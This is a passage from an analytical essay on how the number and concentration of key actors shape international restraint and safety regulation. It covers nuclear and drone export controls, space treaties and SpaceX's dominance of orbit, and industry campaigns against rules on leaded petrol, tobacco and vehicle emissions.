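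A supplier group needs to include only the few states that can build enrichment and reprocessing plants if Kroenig is right, but every seller of reactors and training if Fuhrmann is right.

None of these estimates is very secure. Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which dismantled its own, so reclassifying one or two cases can change the result. Suppliers also choose whom to help. France helped Israel in the 1950s partly because both saw Egypt as an enemy, which was also a reason for Israel to want a bomb. A difference between states that received help and states that did not may therefore be due to the buyers' motives rather than the assistance.

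Lack of demand probably explains more of the gap between the forecasts and the actual total of nine nuclear-armed states than export controls do. Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach counted about 30 countries that had at some point built a facility, sometimes only a laboratory, for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. About 20 never built a weapon, and export controls can't explain why they stopped after getting that far. Groves had named four countries outside the Trust that might one day challenge it: Russia, Sweden, Argentina and Brazil. All four developed nuclear industries, but only Russia built a bomb. Sweden had its own ore and a weapons programme, but gave up the programme in the 1960s.

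Alliances reduced demand too. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and in the 1970s the United States stopped a secret programme in South Korea by threatening to withdraw that protection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that gave up the bomb got access to civilian technology and some assurance that their neighbours had given it up as well. Argentina and Brazil, which had both built enrichment plants, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other.

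Supply controls seem to have helped mainly by delaying nuclear programmes, which gave governments time to change their minds and rivals time to apply pressure. They could not stop a determined state such as North Korea, which built a plutonium reactor from a published British design and fuelled it with its own uranium. Scott Kemp argued in 2014 that small teams in several countries had developed simple centrifuges with little foreign help, so future delays may be shorter.

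### Armed drones and the missile regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) also began with seven states, in 1987, and has grown to 35. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes the regime's strictest category, which covers missiles and drones able to carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members should have "a strong presumption to deny" such exports and may not export factories for making them. The founders wanted to keep countries from acquiring the means to deliver a nuclear warhead, and 500 kilograms was roughly the weight of a simple one.

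Armed drones spread anyway. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that three countries had them in 2010. Drone Wars' *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), updated in November, lists 54 countries, counting only large reusable types. Since the start of 2021, Turkey has supplied 24 countries with their first such drones.

Makers outside the regime are only partly to blame for the spread of armed drones. Iran is outside, and so is China, although it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines. But Turkey has been a member since 1997, and its best-selling drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries only about 150 kilograms, too little for the presumption of denial to apply. The payload limit was meant for nuclear missiles, so it didn't cover a lighter weapon that was good enough for most buyers.

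Refusals may also have encouraged new makers. Turkey asked the United States for armed drones for years without success while it developed its own. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from CNAS, a Washington think tank, attributes the rise of Turkish and Chinese competitors to American adherence to the regime. The dataset also gives some reason to doubt this, since the United States relaxed its policy in 2020 and still made only about 8 per cent of the three countries' armed-drone sales from 2018 to 2023. *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, 2025) attributes Turkey's success to low prices, fast delivery, a combat record and lax export conditions, none of which a looser American rule would change.

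The ranking of sellers depends heavily on what one counts. The table's first and last rows both use figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the first as reported in Truthdig's *The Global Drone Trade, by the Numbers* and the last as reported by Δημητράτος (2026), in *SIPRI*.

| What is counted | Largest sellers | Effective number of sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Drones delivered, armed and unarmed, 2010–14 | Israel 38%, United States 30%, Italy 8% | About 4 |
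| Sales of armed drones by Turkey, China and the United States, 2018–23 | Turkey 65%, China 26%, United States 8% | 2.0 |
| Large military drones, loitering munitions and one-way attack drones delivered, 2022–25 | United States 45%, Iran 40%, Germany 6% | 2.7 |

According to the latest figures, drone exports are about as concentrated as the world's nuclear warheads, which have an effective number of 2.8 holders. The number of countries with armed drones has still kept rising because the leading sellers want to sell. Concentration makes it easier for suppliers to jointly withhold sales, but it doesn't give them a reason to do so.

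The two largest exporters did little to spread the technology to new countries in these years. The United States sent 95 per cent of its drones to Ukraine, and Iran sent 99 per cent to Russia. Turkey delivered only 381 drones, about 2 per cent of the total, but they went to 28 countries. An analysis of only the largest exporters would therefore leave out Turkey, the supplier that mattered most for the number of owners.

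### How the United States reread the rule

From 2017, the United States tried to persuade the other members to relax the guidelines for slower drones. When they did not agree, it changed its own interpretation of them. In July 2020, it began to treat selected drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as if they belonged to the less restricted category. The Biden administration kept this policy. In September 2025, the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports case by case, much as it reviews sales of fighter aircraft. Reuters (2025) reported that the change cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones.

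An American official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* said the aim was to lead the market "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". In the earlier formula, q is close to zero if others will sell, so refusing only loses money. But American sales also lower q for any member that still refuses. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that loosening the rule for drones could make it easier to justify doing the same for conventionally armed ballistic missiles.

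Others thought the rule had never suited drones. Horowitz (2017) argued that drones are aircraft, since they return to base, and that aircraft are too widespread for export groups to control. The Reaper and the TB2 fit that description, but 97 per cent of the drones exported between 2022 and 2025 were loitering munitions and one-way attack drones, which hit their target and explode. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* finds that one-way drones are becoming more like short-range missiles, so the old rule may have been better justified than its critics thought, even if its weight limit was too high.

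The US loosened its drone export controls further in 2026. CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department rule of 14 August raised the flight time at which national-security controls apply from 30 minutes to three hours, but tightened controls on exports to countries under sanctions or embargoes. One reason it gives is that hobbyists can now get technology that only specialised manufacturers once had.

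### Why nuclear entry was slower

Cost is the most obvious difference between nuclear weapons and armed drones. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s. According to Drone Wars, Croatia is paying around $95 million for six TB2 drones with weapons, maintenance and training. But cost can't be the whole explanation, since North Korea built a bomb despite being poor.

Scarce material probably matters more. Nobody can buy weapons-grade uranium or plutonium on the open market, so a new nuclear state has to make its own, which takes specialised plants and usually years. By contrast, the Shahed-136, Iran's main one-way drone, is made largely of foam and plywood, according to *Analysis Of Shahed Drones From Ukraine To The Middle East*. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the United States copied it and had its own version in service after eighteen months.

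Iran, which has pursued both technologies, also shows the difference that visible plants make. It enriched uranium mainly at two sites, Natanz and Fordow, which inspectors could visit and which the United States bombed in June 2025. Its drone industry is spread across military production lines, front companies and nominally civilian firms. The Washington Institute considers this dispersal one reason the drone programme survived large American and Israeli attacks in 2026.

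Civilian parts have weakened controls on both technologies, as the Khan network showed. But drone manufacturers can often replace a part they can no longer import. In 2020 Canada suspended exports of the camera system that Turkey used on the TB2, after Azerbaijan used the drones in its war with Armenia. Turkey switched to a camera made by a Turkish company. Centrifuge parts are harder to replace because the rotors must spin at extreme speeds for months without breaking.

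Governments were also willing to give up much more to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons than that of armed drones. A new nuclear state could threaten the countries that supplied it, whereas a TB2 drone sold to Togo poses no danger to Turkey. In the formula, H is large for nuclear technology and close to zero for the TB2, so Turkey would have had little reason to refuse the sale even if it had been the world's only supplier.

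Drone parts may still offer a chokepoint, though finished drones do not. In October 2026, China announced tighter export controls on some higher-risk drone equipment, including certain autopilots and engines, and looser ones on items now common in civilian use (Chen, 2026, *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*). *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that the new controls cover components that Russia uses in its Shahed-type drones. The controls took effect only on 18 November, and their impact will depend on how strictly China applies them and whether Russia can find or make substitutes.

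## Outer space: more spacefaring states, one dominant operator

Rockets that can reach orbit have spread far more slowly than armed drones. In 1966, when governments negotiated the Outer Space Treaty, only the Soviet Union, the United States and France had put a satellite into orbit with their own rockets, and the first two made nearly all the launches. Eleven states have now done it, and about 90 have owned a satellite. But since 2019 the American company SpaceX has come to operate about two-thirds of all working satellites. The number of actors and their concentration have both risen, which makes it easier to separate their effects.

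### What two launching states agreed

President Lyndon Johnson called for a treaty on 7 May 1966, and the Soviet Union made its own proposal three weeks later. Both submitted drafts on 16 June. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American draft dealt only with the Moon and other celestial bodies. The Soviet draft covered all of outer space, and the United States accepted the wider scope. Johnson confirmed on 8 December that the negotiators had agreed on a text (*Statement by the President Announcing the Reaching of an Agreement*, 1966).

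The formal talks took place in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), which had 28 members and decided by consensus, as it still does. But the members worked from drafts by the two key actors, the United States and the Soviet Union. The minutes of one meeting show delegates from countries such as Hungary, India and Mexico discussing article VIII of the Soviet draft together with the matching article 10 of the American one.

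The treaty forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space. It also bans military bases and weapons tests on the Moon, and no state may claim territory there. The Foreign Service Journal (2017) lists the ban on territorial claims among the original American proposals.

Neither side gave up much by signing the treaty. A bomb in orbit would have been less accurate and harder to control than a missile in a silo. Neither government knew who would reach the Moon first, so an unclaimed Moon was safer for both than a race to claim it. Verification was not an obstacle either. FAS reports that the United States had supported a similar UN resolution in 1963, even without verification provisions, because American tracking systems seemed good enough to detect weapons in orbit. The treaty also did not restrict what both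 countries valued most, their reconnaissance satellites and the long-range missiles that pass through space on the way to their targets.

The treaty doesn't define where space begins or what a "peaceful" use is, and it doesn't mention conventional weapons in orbit or weapons that attack satellites from the ground. The Soviet Union was soon testing a system that would send a nuclear warhead into orbit. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in November 1967 that this did not break the treaty, because the warhead would come down before completing one circuit. A stricter text might have led to an early crisis, or the Soviet Union might never have signed it.

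The treaty's compromise on private companies became more important later. The Soviet Union had wanted only governments to operate in space, while the United States wanted to let companies in. Under the treaty, companies may operate in space, but each government must authorise and supervise its own country's companies.

### More members and weaker rules

Four more treaties followed, on rescuing astronauts (1968), liability for damage (1972), registering space objects (1975) and the Moon (1979). Secure World Foundation's *Growth of Committee membership and universalisation of the five United Nations treaties* (2025) lists 116 parties to the Outer Space Treaty, 100 each to the rescue and liability treaties, and 76 to the registration treaty. The Moon Agreement has only 17 parties after Saudi Arabia's withdrawal in January 2024, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

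The Moon Agreement makes the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and commits its parties to set up an international system for sharing them once mining becomes feasible. The countries most likely to mine the Moon therefore had the most to lose. The UN committee's 47 members adopted the text by consensus, so the committee's size did not prevent agreement. The treaty failed later, when the key actors declined to ratify it.

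The table compares the growth in the number of spacefaring states with the rules the committee produced. The second column counts every state that had launched a satellite on its own rocket by the date shown, including Britain, which did so only once, in 1971.

| Year | States that had launched a satellite | Committee members | What the committee produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3 | 28 | Outer Space Treaty |
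| 1979 | 6 | 47 | Moon Agreement, the last of four more treaties |
| 2007 | 8 | 67 | Voluntary guidelines on debris |
| 2019 | 10 | 92 | 21 voluntary guidelines on the long-term use of space |
| 2026 | 11 | 110 | No agreed report on its June session |

The debris guidelines advise operators to empty the fuel tanks of used rocket stages so that the stages don't explode, to move old satellites out of busy orbits, and to avoid destroying satellites on purpose. A group of about a dozen space agencies wrote a first version in 2002, and the UN committee based its own on it. This arrangement resembles Falkner's proposal to attach a small club to a universal body, although the guidelines are not binding.

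The committee now struggles even with procedure. *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026) describes a June session that ended without an agreed report, and so without an agenda for 2027. Martinez, who writes for Secure World Foundation, an observer at the committee, thinks the committee's growth slows decisions and forces members to accept weaker agreements. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 151 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to increase the committee's membership (*Increase in the membership of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses*, 2024).

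Martinez also blames tension between the major powers and a cash crisis at the UN, which cut the session from eight days to seven. In one dispute, China and several other countries insisted on keeping the term "developing countries", which the United States had rejected in February. The United States and China could have had this dispute even in a much smaller committee.

### Satellites destroyed on purpose

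Three states have destroyed their own satellites in weapons tests since 2007. Debris in low orbits soon falls into the atmosphere and burns up, but debris in higher orbits can stay up for decades, so the altitude of a test matters as much as the number of pieces it creates.

| Test | Altitude | Trackable pieces | What became of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | About 860 km | About 3,500 | Most are still in orbit |
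| India, March 2019 | About 280 km | About 130 | All had burned up by 2022 |
| Russia, November 2021 | About 480 km | More than 1,500 | Most have burned up |

The United States had done the same in 1985, and in 2008 it shot down a failing satellite at low altitude. *Satellite statistics* (Jonathan's Space Pages, 2026), by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, lists 2,650 pieces of debris from anti-satellite weapons still in orbit in late November 2026. They make up 24 per cent of all catalogued debris, and most probably come from the Chinese test.

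Olson's argument suggests why such tests happen. A state that creates debris bears only part of the harm, roughly in proportion to its share of the satellites at risk. Russia now has about 2 per cent of the world's working satellites and China 9 per cent, so a test would harm China more than it would have in 2007. But a state's own risk doesn't always deter it. Russia's 2021 test forced the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, to shelter in their capsules.

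In April 2022 the United States pledged not to test missiles launched from the ground or the air by destroying satellites, and more than 35 countries have since made the same pledge. That December, 155 states voted for a UN resolution calling on all states to do so. China and Russia voted against it and India abstained. Of the four states that have destroyed a satellite with such a missile, only the United States has made the pledge, so the number of supporters greatly overstates what the pledge has achieved.

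### Why the treaties stopped

The committee's growth explains some of the difficulty but not the timing. Suppose each member has a 1 per cent chance of blocking any given text. The chance that nobody blocks it is then 75 per cent with 28 members and 33 per cent with 110. But the committee grew only from 47 members when it adopted the Moon Agreement to 53 a year later, which lowers the chance from 62 to 59 per cent. Either something else must have changed around 1980, or the committee had already dealt with the easy problems.

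Even then, having few actors was not enough to solve the harder problems. In 1978 and 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons, when no other country had any. They reached no agreement, and the talks ended after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

Military use better explains the lack of limits on weapons. Armies now rely on satellites to navigate, communicate and find targets, so an enemy has more reason to destroy those satellites. An interceptor built for missile defence can also hit a satellite, which makes a ban on anti-satellite weapons hard to define and check. In 2008, Russia and China proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space. The United States objected that it had no means of verification and didn't cover missiles fired from the ground, the type China had just tested, and this disagreement among three governments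 was enough to cause a deadlock.

Commercial value helps explain the fate of the Moon Agreement, because agreeing to share the Moon's resources was easier while nobody could reach them cheaply. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own resources they extract in space, and since 2020 it has signed up about 60 countries to the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that accept such extraction. China and Russia have stayed out and are planning a Moon base of their own.

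The International Telecommunication Union, a far larger UN body with 194 member states, still makes binding rules for satellites. It revises its treaty on radio frequencies every few years. Two satellites that transmit on the same frequency can interfere with each other's signals, so an operator that ignores the rules damages its own service too. By contrast, a state that carries out a destructive weapons test gains a military advantage and leaves most of the debris problem to others. This difference in incentives seems to matter more than the number of members.

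### One company with two-thirds of the satellites

Fewer than 2,000 active satellites circled Earth at the start of 2019, according to Space Daily (2026). McDowell counted 17,316 on 26 November 2026, of which 11,177, or 64.5 per cent, belonged to Starlink, SpaceX's internet network. azmth's *How many satellites are in orbit right now?* (2026), which uses a different catalogue, puts the total at 16,931 and Starlink's share at 66 per cent. The next-largest networks are OneWeb with 651 satellites, Amazon Leo with 427, and the Chinese networks Qianfan with 275 and Guowang with 249.

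azmth does not break down the last 3,859 satellites by operator, but this hardly affects the result. If each of them belonged to a different operator, the HHI would be 0.44 and the effective number of operators 2.3. If one operator had them all, the effective number would be 2.0.

SpaceX also launches most of the world's satellites, including some of its competitors'. In 2025 it made 165 of 325 launches, or 51 per cent, and carried 85 per cent of the satellites, according to Via Satellite's *BryceTech Report Shows SpaceX Accounted for 50% of Launches in 2025* (2026). The table uses figures for the first half of 2026 from BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* (2026).

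| What is counted | Largest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Working satellites, by operator, November 2026 | SpaceX, 66% | 2.0–2.3 |
| Working satellites, by country, November 2026 | United States, 75% | 1.7 |
| Launches, by country, first half of 2026 | United States, 61% | 2.2 |
| Spacecraft launched, by launch company, first half of 2026 | SpaceX, about 78% | 1.5–1.7 |

SpaceX's launch lead may have started to shrink. It launched about 86 per cent of spacecraft in the first quarter of 2026 and 69 per cent in the second, though BryceTech regards changes of this kind as modest fluctuation. Kadoa's *SpaceX has launched more mass than the rest of the world combined* (2026) reports that SpaceX carried 2,330 tonnes to orbit in 2025 and 1,683 tonnes between January and 14 November 2026. At that rate it would finish the year about 17 per cent below 2025.

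### Avoiding collisions

Concentration makes it simpler to keep satellites apart. The HHI is the probability that two satellites picked at random have the same operator. By azmth's figures, both belong to SpaceX in 44 per cent of pairs, so the company could decide by itself how to avoid a collision between them. In another 45 per cent, only one belongs to SpaceX, so the other satellite's operator has only SpaceX to deal with. The remaining 11 or 12 per cent of pairs don't involve SpaceX. Real encounters depend on which orbits the satellites use, so these figures are only a rough guide.

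One operator can also change the behaviour of thousands of satellites with a single decision. In January 2026 SpaceX said it would lower about 4,400 of them from 550 to 480 kilometres, where a failed satellite falls out of orbit much sooner. McDowell lists 14 dead Starlink satellites still in orbit, compared with more than 3,000 from all other operators, many of them decades old.

Coordination still fails between SpaceX and operators that don't share good data. Altagrove reports that Starlink satellites made 148,696 avoidance manoeuvres between June and November 2025, or more than 800 a day. SpaceX complained that other operators had supplied physically implausible predicted paths. In December 2025 it said that a newly launched Chinese satellite had passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite without coordination. In 2021 China had told the UN that its space station had twice had to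 dodge Starlink satellites.

SpaceX's interest in clean orbits is strongest where its own satellites fly. It has 76 per cent of the working satellites in what McDowell classes as lower low Earth orbit, so by Olson's reasoning it should be willing to pay for a lot of safety there. But that region contains only 32 pieces of catalogued debris, while the upper region has 9,166 and no working Starlink satellites. Some of that debris will eventually sink through SpaceX's orbits, but the company would get only a small part of the benefit from removing it. It also bears almost none of the harm if old satellites pollute the upper atmosphere as they burn up.

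### Licences and bargaining power

Because the Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for their companies' activities in space, the United States can set rules for three-quarters of the world's working satellites without negotiating with other countries. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellite networks, began requiring operators to remove satellites from low orbit within five years of the end of their mission, compared with 25 years under the usual international guideline. The rule also covers foreign operators that want to serve American customers. The FCC also requires SpaceX to report on its avoidance manoeuvres every six months, which is how outsiders know how many it makes.

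The same arrangement makes safety in orbit depend on one government's willingness to be strict with a company it needs. In June 2025, when President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would retire the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts. Musk withdrew the threat within hours, but NASA had no other American spacecraft in regular service for its crews. Fines are a weak alternative to cancelling contracts. In 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed fining SpaceX $633,009 for two launches that allegedly broke licence conditions, a trivial sum for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

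Regulators also have to consider SpaceX's competitors. New Space Economy reports that Amazon had 241 satellites in April 2026, but its licence required 1,618 by 30 July. It had 427 in late November. Enforcing the deadline strictly would weaken SpaceX's main American rival.

A shortage of rockets holds these rivals back. Canales (2026), in *Every Constellation Is Now a Starship Derivative*, argues that launch capacity has become the industry's scarcest input and that every operator's schedule now depends on Starship, the rocket SpaceX is developing. Outside China, launch is therefore close to a chokepoint, but SpaceX controls it and has no particular reason to use it to make other operators fly safely. Amazon and OneWeb have bought launches from SpaceX while competing with its Starlink service.

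China has its own rockets, so American licences and SpaceX's launch prices do little to constrain it. China in Space's *China's Mega-Constellations Mega-Article* covers six planned Chinese networks totalling 50,730 satellites. If China launched a quarter of them, it would have more than Starlink has today. Progress has been slow so far. The blog CIS 471 (2025) reported that Qianfan was having trouble finding rockets, that 14 of its first 90 satellites had not reached their planned altitude, and that an upper stage had broken into more than 300 trackable pieces.

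SpaceX's lead gives China a reason to launch satellites quickly, particularly since Ukraine's army showed how useful Starlink is in a war. The lead also makes a treaty limiting the number of satellites less likely. A limit now would leave the United States far ahead, much as a freeze on missiles would have in 1962, so China has little reason to accept one before it has caught up.

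## How concentrated industries have blocked safety rules

SpaceX has power over its regulators because the American government needs its rockets. Companies that governments could easily do without have also defeated safety rules, by lobbying together or casting doubt on the evidence of harm. When a rule is blocked, every producer avoids it, including those that did nothing to stop it. Blocking a rule is therefore a public good within the industry, and Olson's reasoning about who will provide such a good applies to obstruction as well as restraint.

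Let V be the profit that a rule would cost the industry, F one firm's share of that loss, C the cost of a campaign against the rule, and p the amount by which the campaign raises the chance of defeating it. The firm gains by paying for the whole campaign itself if

p × F × V > C.

Suppose a rule would cost an industry 100 and prevent harm worth 1,000, spread evenly across ten million people. A campaign against the rule costs 5 and raises the chance of defeating it by 50 percentage points. A firm that would bear 40 per cent of the industry's loss can expect to save 20, so it will pay for the whole campaign itself. If the industry had a thousand equal firms, more than 100 would have to split the cost for each to expect a net gain. A campaign for the rule with the same cost and effect would need more than 100,000 contributors, because each person has only 0.0001 at stake.

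Whether a firm needs its rivals' help to block a safety rule depends on the method. To cast doubt on the science, one firm can pay for a study that all the others can cite. But hiding a safer technology works only if every firm that has it keeps quiet, because if even one sells it, regulators can see that it is practical.

### Leaded petrol

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped petrol from igniting too early in an engine. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, reports that one of them, Thomas Midgley, expected the additive to earn about $36 million a year. In 1924 GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell it, and DuPont, which owned part of GM, manufactured it. A carmaker, an oil company and a chemical company all profited from lead in petrol. Ethyl was the only American supplier until 1948.

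Several scientists had warned GM that leaded petrol was dangerous before sales began in 1923. In October 1924, lead poisoning drove workers at Standard Oil's New Jersey refinery violently insane, and five died within a week. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson, who predicted in 1925 that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens".

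At a government conference in May 1925, the companies argued that they had no alternative to lead. But GM had studied alcohol as an anti-knock fuel since 1916, and a few months after the conference a Standard executive privately described benzene blends as equal or superior to Ethyl's petrol. In January 1926, a panel of medical experts found "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might be harmful and asked for the research to continue.

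Research continued, but the lead industry paid for it. Robert Kehoe, who led most of it, was Ethyl's medical director and ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. He taught that lead was naturally present in the body and harmless below a certain level, which he put at 60 micrograms per decilitre of blood for children. That was six times the level that concerned American health officials by the 1990s. Kovarik quotes a federal official who called it "extremely unusual" for one small group to do all the research on a medical question.

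The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who needed uncontaminated samples to measure the age of the Earth. He found lead almost everywhere and concluded in 1965 that most of it came from industry. He then lost research funding, and oil industry figures on a university board pressed for his dismissal.

By then the owners' interests had changed. GM and Standard sold Ethyl in 1962, when GM had been working on catalytic converters for at least four years. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut other exhaust pollutants by 90 per cent, and GM chose converters as the best way to do it. Lead ruins a converter, so GM needed unleaded petrol.

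The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first health-based limit on lead in petrol in December 1973. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) describe how they drafted it. A lobbyist for an additive maker offered Hanson a better-paid job, and an industry delegation told the agency's head that people needed lead for healthy growth. Opponents predicted that up to 50 refineries might close, but only one small refinery did. Outside the industry, the federal health department also opposed the rule, and many specialists feared that it would draw attention away from lead paint.

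Ethyl and DuPont sued to block the rule limiting lead in petrol. A three-judge appeal panel struck it down, but the full court restored it in March 1976, 53 years after leaded petrol went on sale. Between the late 1970s and 1999–2002, the share of young American children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98 per cent.

Concentration can't explain why the lead additive makers lost in the 1970s. Four companies supplied the whole American market in 1974. Their effective number was 3.3, almost the same as the 3.4 for companies with rights to sell CFCs in 1986. DuPont was the largest in both markets. It went to court to defend lead but came to support limits on CFCs, whose substitutes it hoped to sell. Refiners could replace lead by changing how they made petrol, which would have earned an additive maker nothing.

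### The last maker of the additive

As rich countries gave up leaded petrol, the number of suppliers fell further. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that in 1993–94 the two largest, Ethyl and the British company Octel, agreed that Ethyl would close its plant and buy from Octel. The companies settled without admitting a violation. UNEP describes Octel, since renamed Innospec, as the world's last maker of tetraethyl lead and reports that it resisted the campaign to end leaded petrol, which 117 countries still allowed in 2002.

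A sole supplier can't leave it to other firms to fight a safety rule, and it keeps everything it gains from delay. In 2010 Innospec's British subsidiary pleaded guilty to bribing Indonesian officials and was fined $12.7 million, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Innospec Ltd*. *Supersize me* (Vitou and Kovalevsky, 2014) reproduces the remarks of the judge who sentenced four Innospec managers and executives. The judge said the company had paid agents millions of dollars, some of it for officials who could delay the switch to unleaded fuel in Indonesia, and had also paid to sabotage tests of a rival product in Iraq.

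The same concentration meant that governments could have ended the additive's legal supply everywhere by closing one company's production, Innospec's. Britain banned leaded petrol at home in 2000 but let Innospec keep exporting the additive. In the export-control formula, H was small for Britain because children in other countries breathed the lead. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

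### The cigarette companies' joint campaign

In December 1953, American newspapers reported that cigarette tar caused tumours when researchers painted it on mice. That month the heads of the main cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a joint response. Of the six largest, only Liggett & Myers stayed away. In January 1954 the others published a statement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to pay for research into tobacco and health.

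The research body the companies created spent hundreds of millions of dollars over four decades. Much of the money supported respectable work on the general causes of cancer, which let the companies say that scientists were still investigating while they funded few direct tests of smoking. Company lawyers chose some of the other projects, partly to find expert witnesses for lawsuits. The companies competed fiercely for customers, but all benefited if smokers thought the science was unsettled.

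The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under an anti-racketeering law. CNNMoney (2006) reports that the judge, Gladys Kessler, traced the conspiracy back to the Plaza Hotel meeting. Her 1,682-page opinion found that the companies had hidden the risks of smoking and marketed cigarettes to children for decades, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al* records that appeal judges upheld part of the decision and that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

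The government had sought $280 billion of past profits, but an appeal court ruled that the racketeering law didn't allow this. Kessler instead ordered the companies to publish corrections. In 2017, after years of appeals and 64 years after the meeting, the corrections began to appear in newspapers and on television.

The judgment rests on the companies' own documents, so it is strong evidence that they acted together. It can't show how much sooner Congress would have acted without their campaign, because tobacco-growing states also had influential senators and tens of millions of voters smoked.

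Liggett, the smallest member of the tobacco alliance, was the first to break with it. In 1996, with about 2 per cent of the American market, it began to settle lawsuits that the other companies were still fighting. A year later it admitted that smoking causes cancer. Liggett earned only a small share of the profits that the joint defence protected, but one large verdict could have bankrupted it.

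### Carmakers that agreed not to compete

In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued GM, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. According to Time, the department accused them of "hindering and delaying" pollution controls since as early as 1953, and listed seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators. A 1955 agreement had let the companies use one another's pollution-control patents for free. This could spread a good invention quickly, but it also removed much of the reward for inventing one.

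The companies settled that October without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. The settlement banned them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). Because they settled, no court decided whether they had delayed anything. Even the plaintiffs in later private lawsuits were not trying to prove any specific delay, as the court noted in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*.

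Events in California give some support to the accusation. State law required exhaust controls on new cars once officials had approved at least two devices. The four carmakers said they could not be ready before the 1967 models. They could keep quiet about what was possible, but they could not stop independent suppliers from demonstrating it, and in 1964 California approved four of the suppliers' devices. The approval made controls compulsory on 1966 models, and the carmakers then met that date with their own equipment.

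European regulators had better evidence in a later case because one of the companies confessed. The European Commission found in 2021 that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen Group had colluded over systems that remove nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. Euronews (2021) reports that from June 2009 to October 2014 they agreed not to clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although their technology could do better. A company can normally choose to do only what the law requires, but these companies broke the law by agreeing to do so. The agreement assured each of them that no rival would win customers with a cleaner car or give regulators a reason to tighten the limit.

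The fines came to €875 million, of which Volkswagen owed €502.3 million and BMW €372.8 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel, according to Reed Smith (2021). Offering full immunity to the first company that confesses can break up a small group, because each member knows that only one can escape entirely. This works only where the joint conduct is illegal, and joint lobbying is generally legal.

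### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting pesticide that the Montreal Protocol also covers, is the closest comparison with CFCs. Farmers used the gas to sterilise soil before planting strawberries and tomatoes. The two American makers of methyl bromide were Ethyl and Great Lakes Chemical, which was also Octel's parent company. In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 tonnes, almost 40 per cent of the world total.

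Rich countries agreed to stop using methyl bromide by 2005, apart from exempted uses. The treaty's test for exempting a use was much looser than the one for CFCs. CFCs could be exempted only for uses necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, a government only had to find that farmers lacked a workable alternative and that losing the gas would cause "significant market disruption".

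The Pesticide Action Network, which campaigned against the exemptions, reports that governments requested 14,000 tons for 2005, including 9,500 tons for the United States. American negotiators warned that a refusal could destroy domestic support for the treaty. NRDC's *A Bit of Good News for the Ozone Layer* reports that the United States then accounted for about 90 per cent of all exemptions year after year and continued to seek them for crops until 2016. Exemptions for treating traded goods against pests remain.

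Unlike DuPont with CFCs, the makers of methyl bromide had no substitute to sell, and their customers also wanted to keep using the chemical. Vegetable Growers News' *Phase-Out Continues; Critical Use Exemptions Continue* (2007) reports that many growers of tomatoes, peppers and strawberries could not find good alternatives. The treaty's technical committee had concluded in 1998 that alternatives existed for 95 per cent of uses, but this did not mean they were equally cheap on every farm. Producers also sat on the committee and disputed its findings.

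The exemptions delayed the phase-out but did not stop it. World use had already fallen to about 30 per cent of its 1991 level when governments met to consider the requests for 2005.

### When concentration favours obstruction

The table compares the American makers in these cases with the CFC makers.

| Case | Main US makers | Could they profit from a substitute? | Did a powerful company want the rule? | Outcome |
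|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, 1925–47 | 1 | No | No | No federal limit |
| Leaded petrol, 1970s | 4 | No | Yes, carmakers needed unleaded petrol | Limits from 1976 |
| Cigarettes, 1954–2000 | 6 | No | No | Warnings and advertising limits only |
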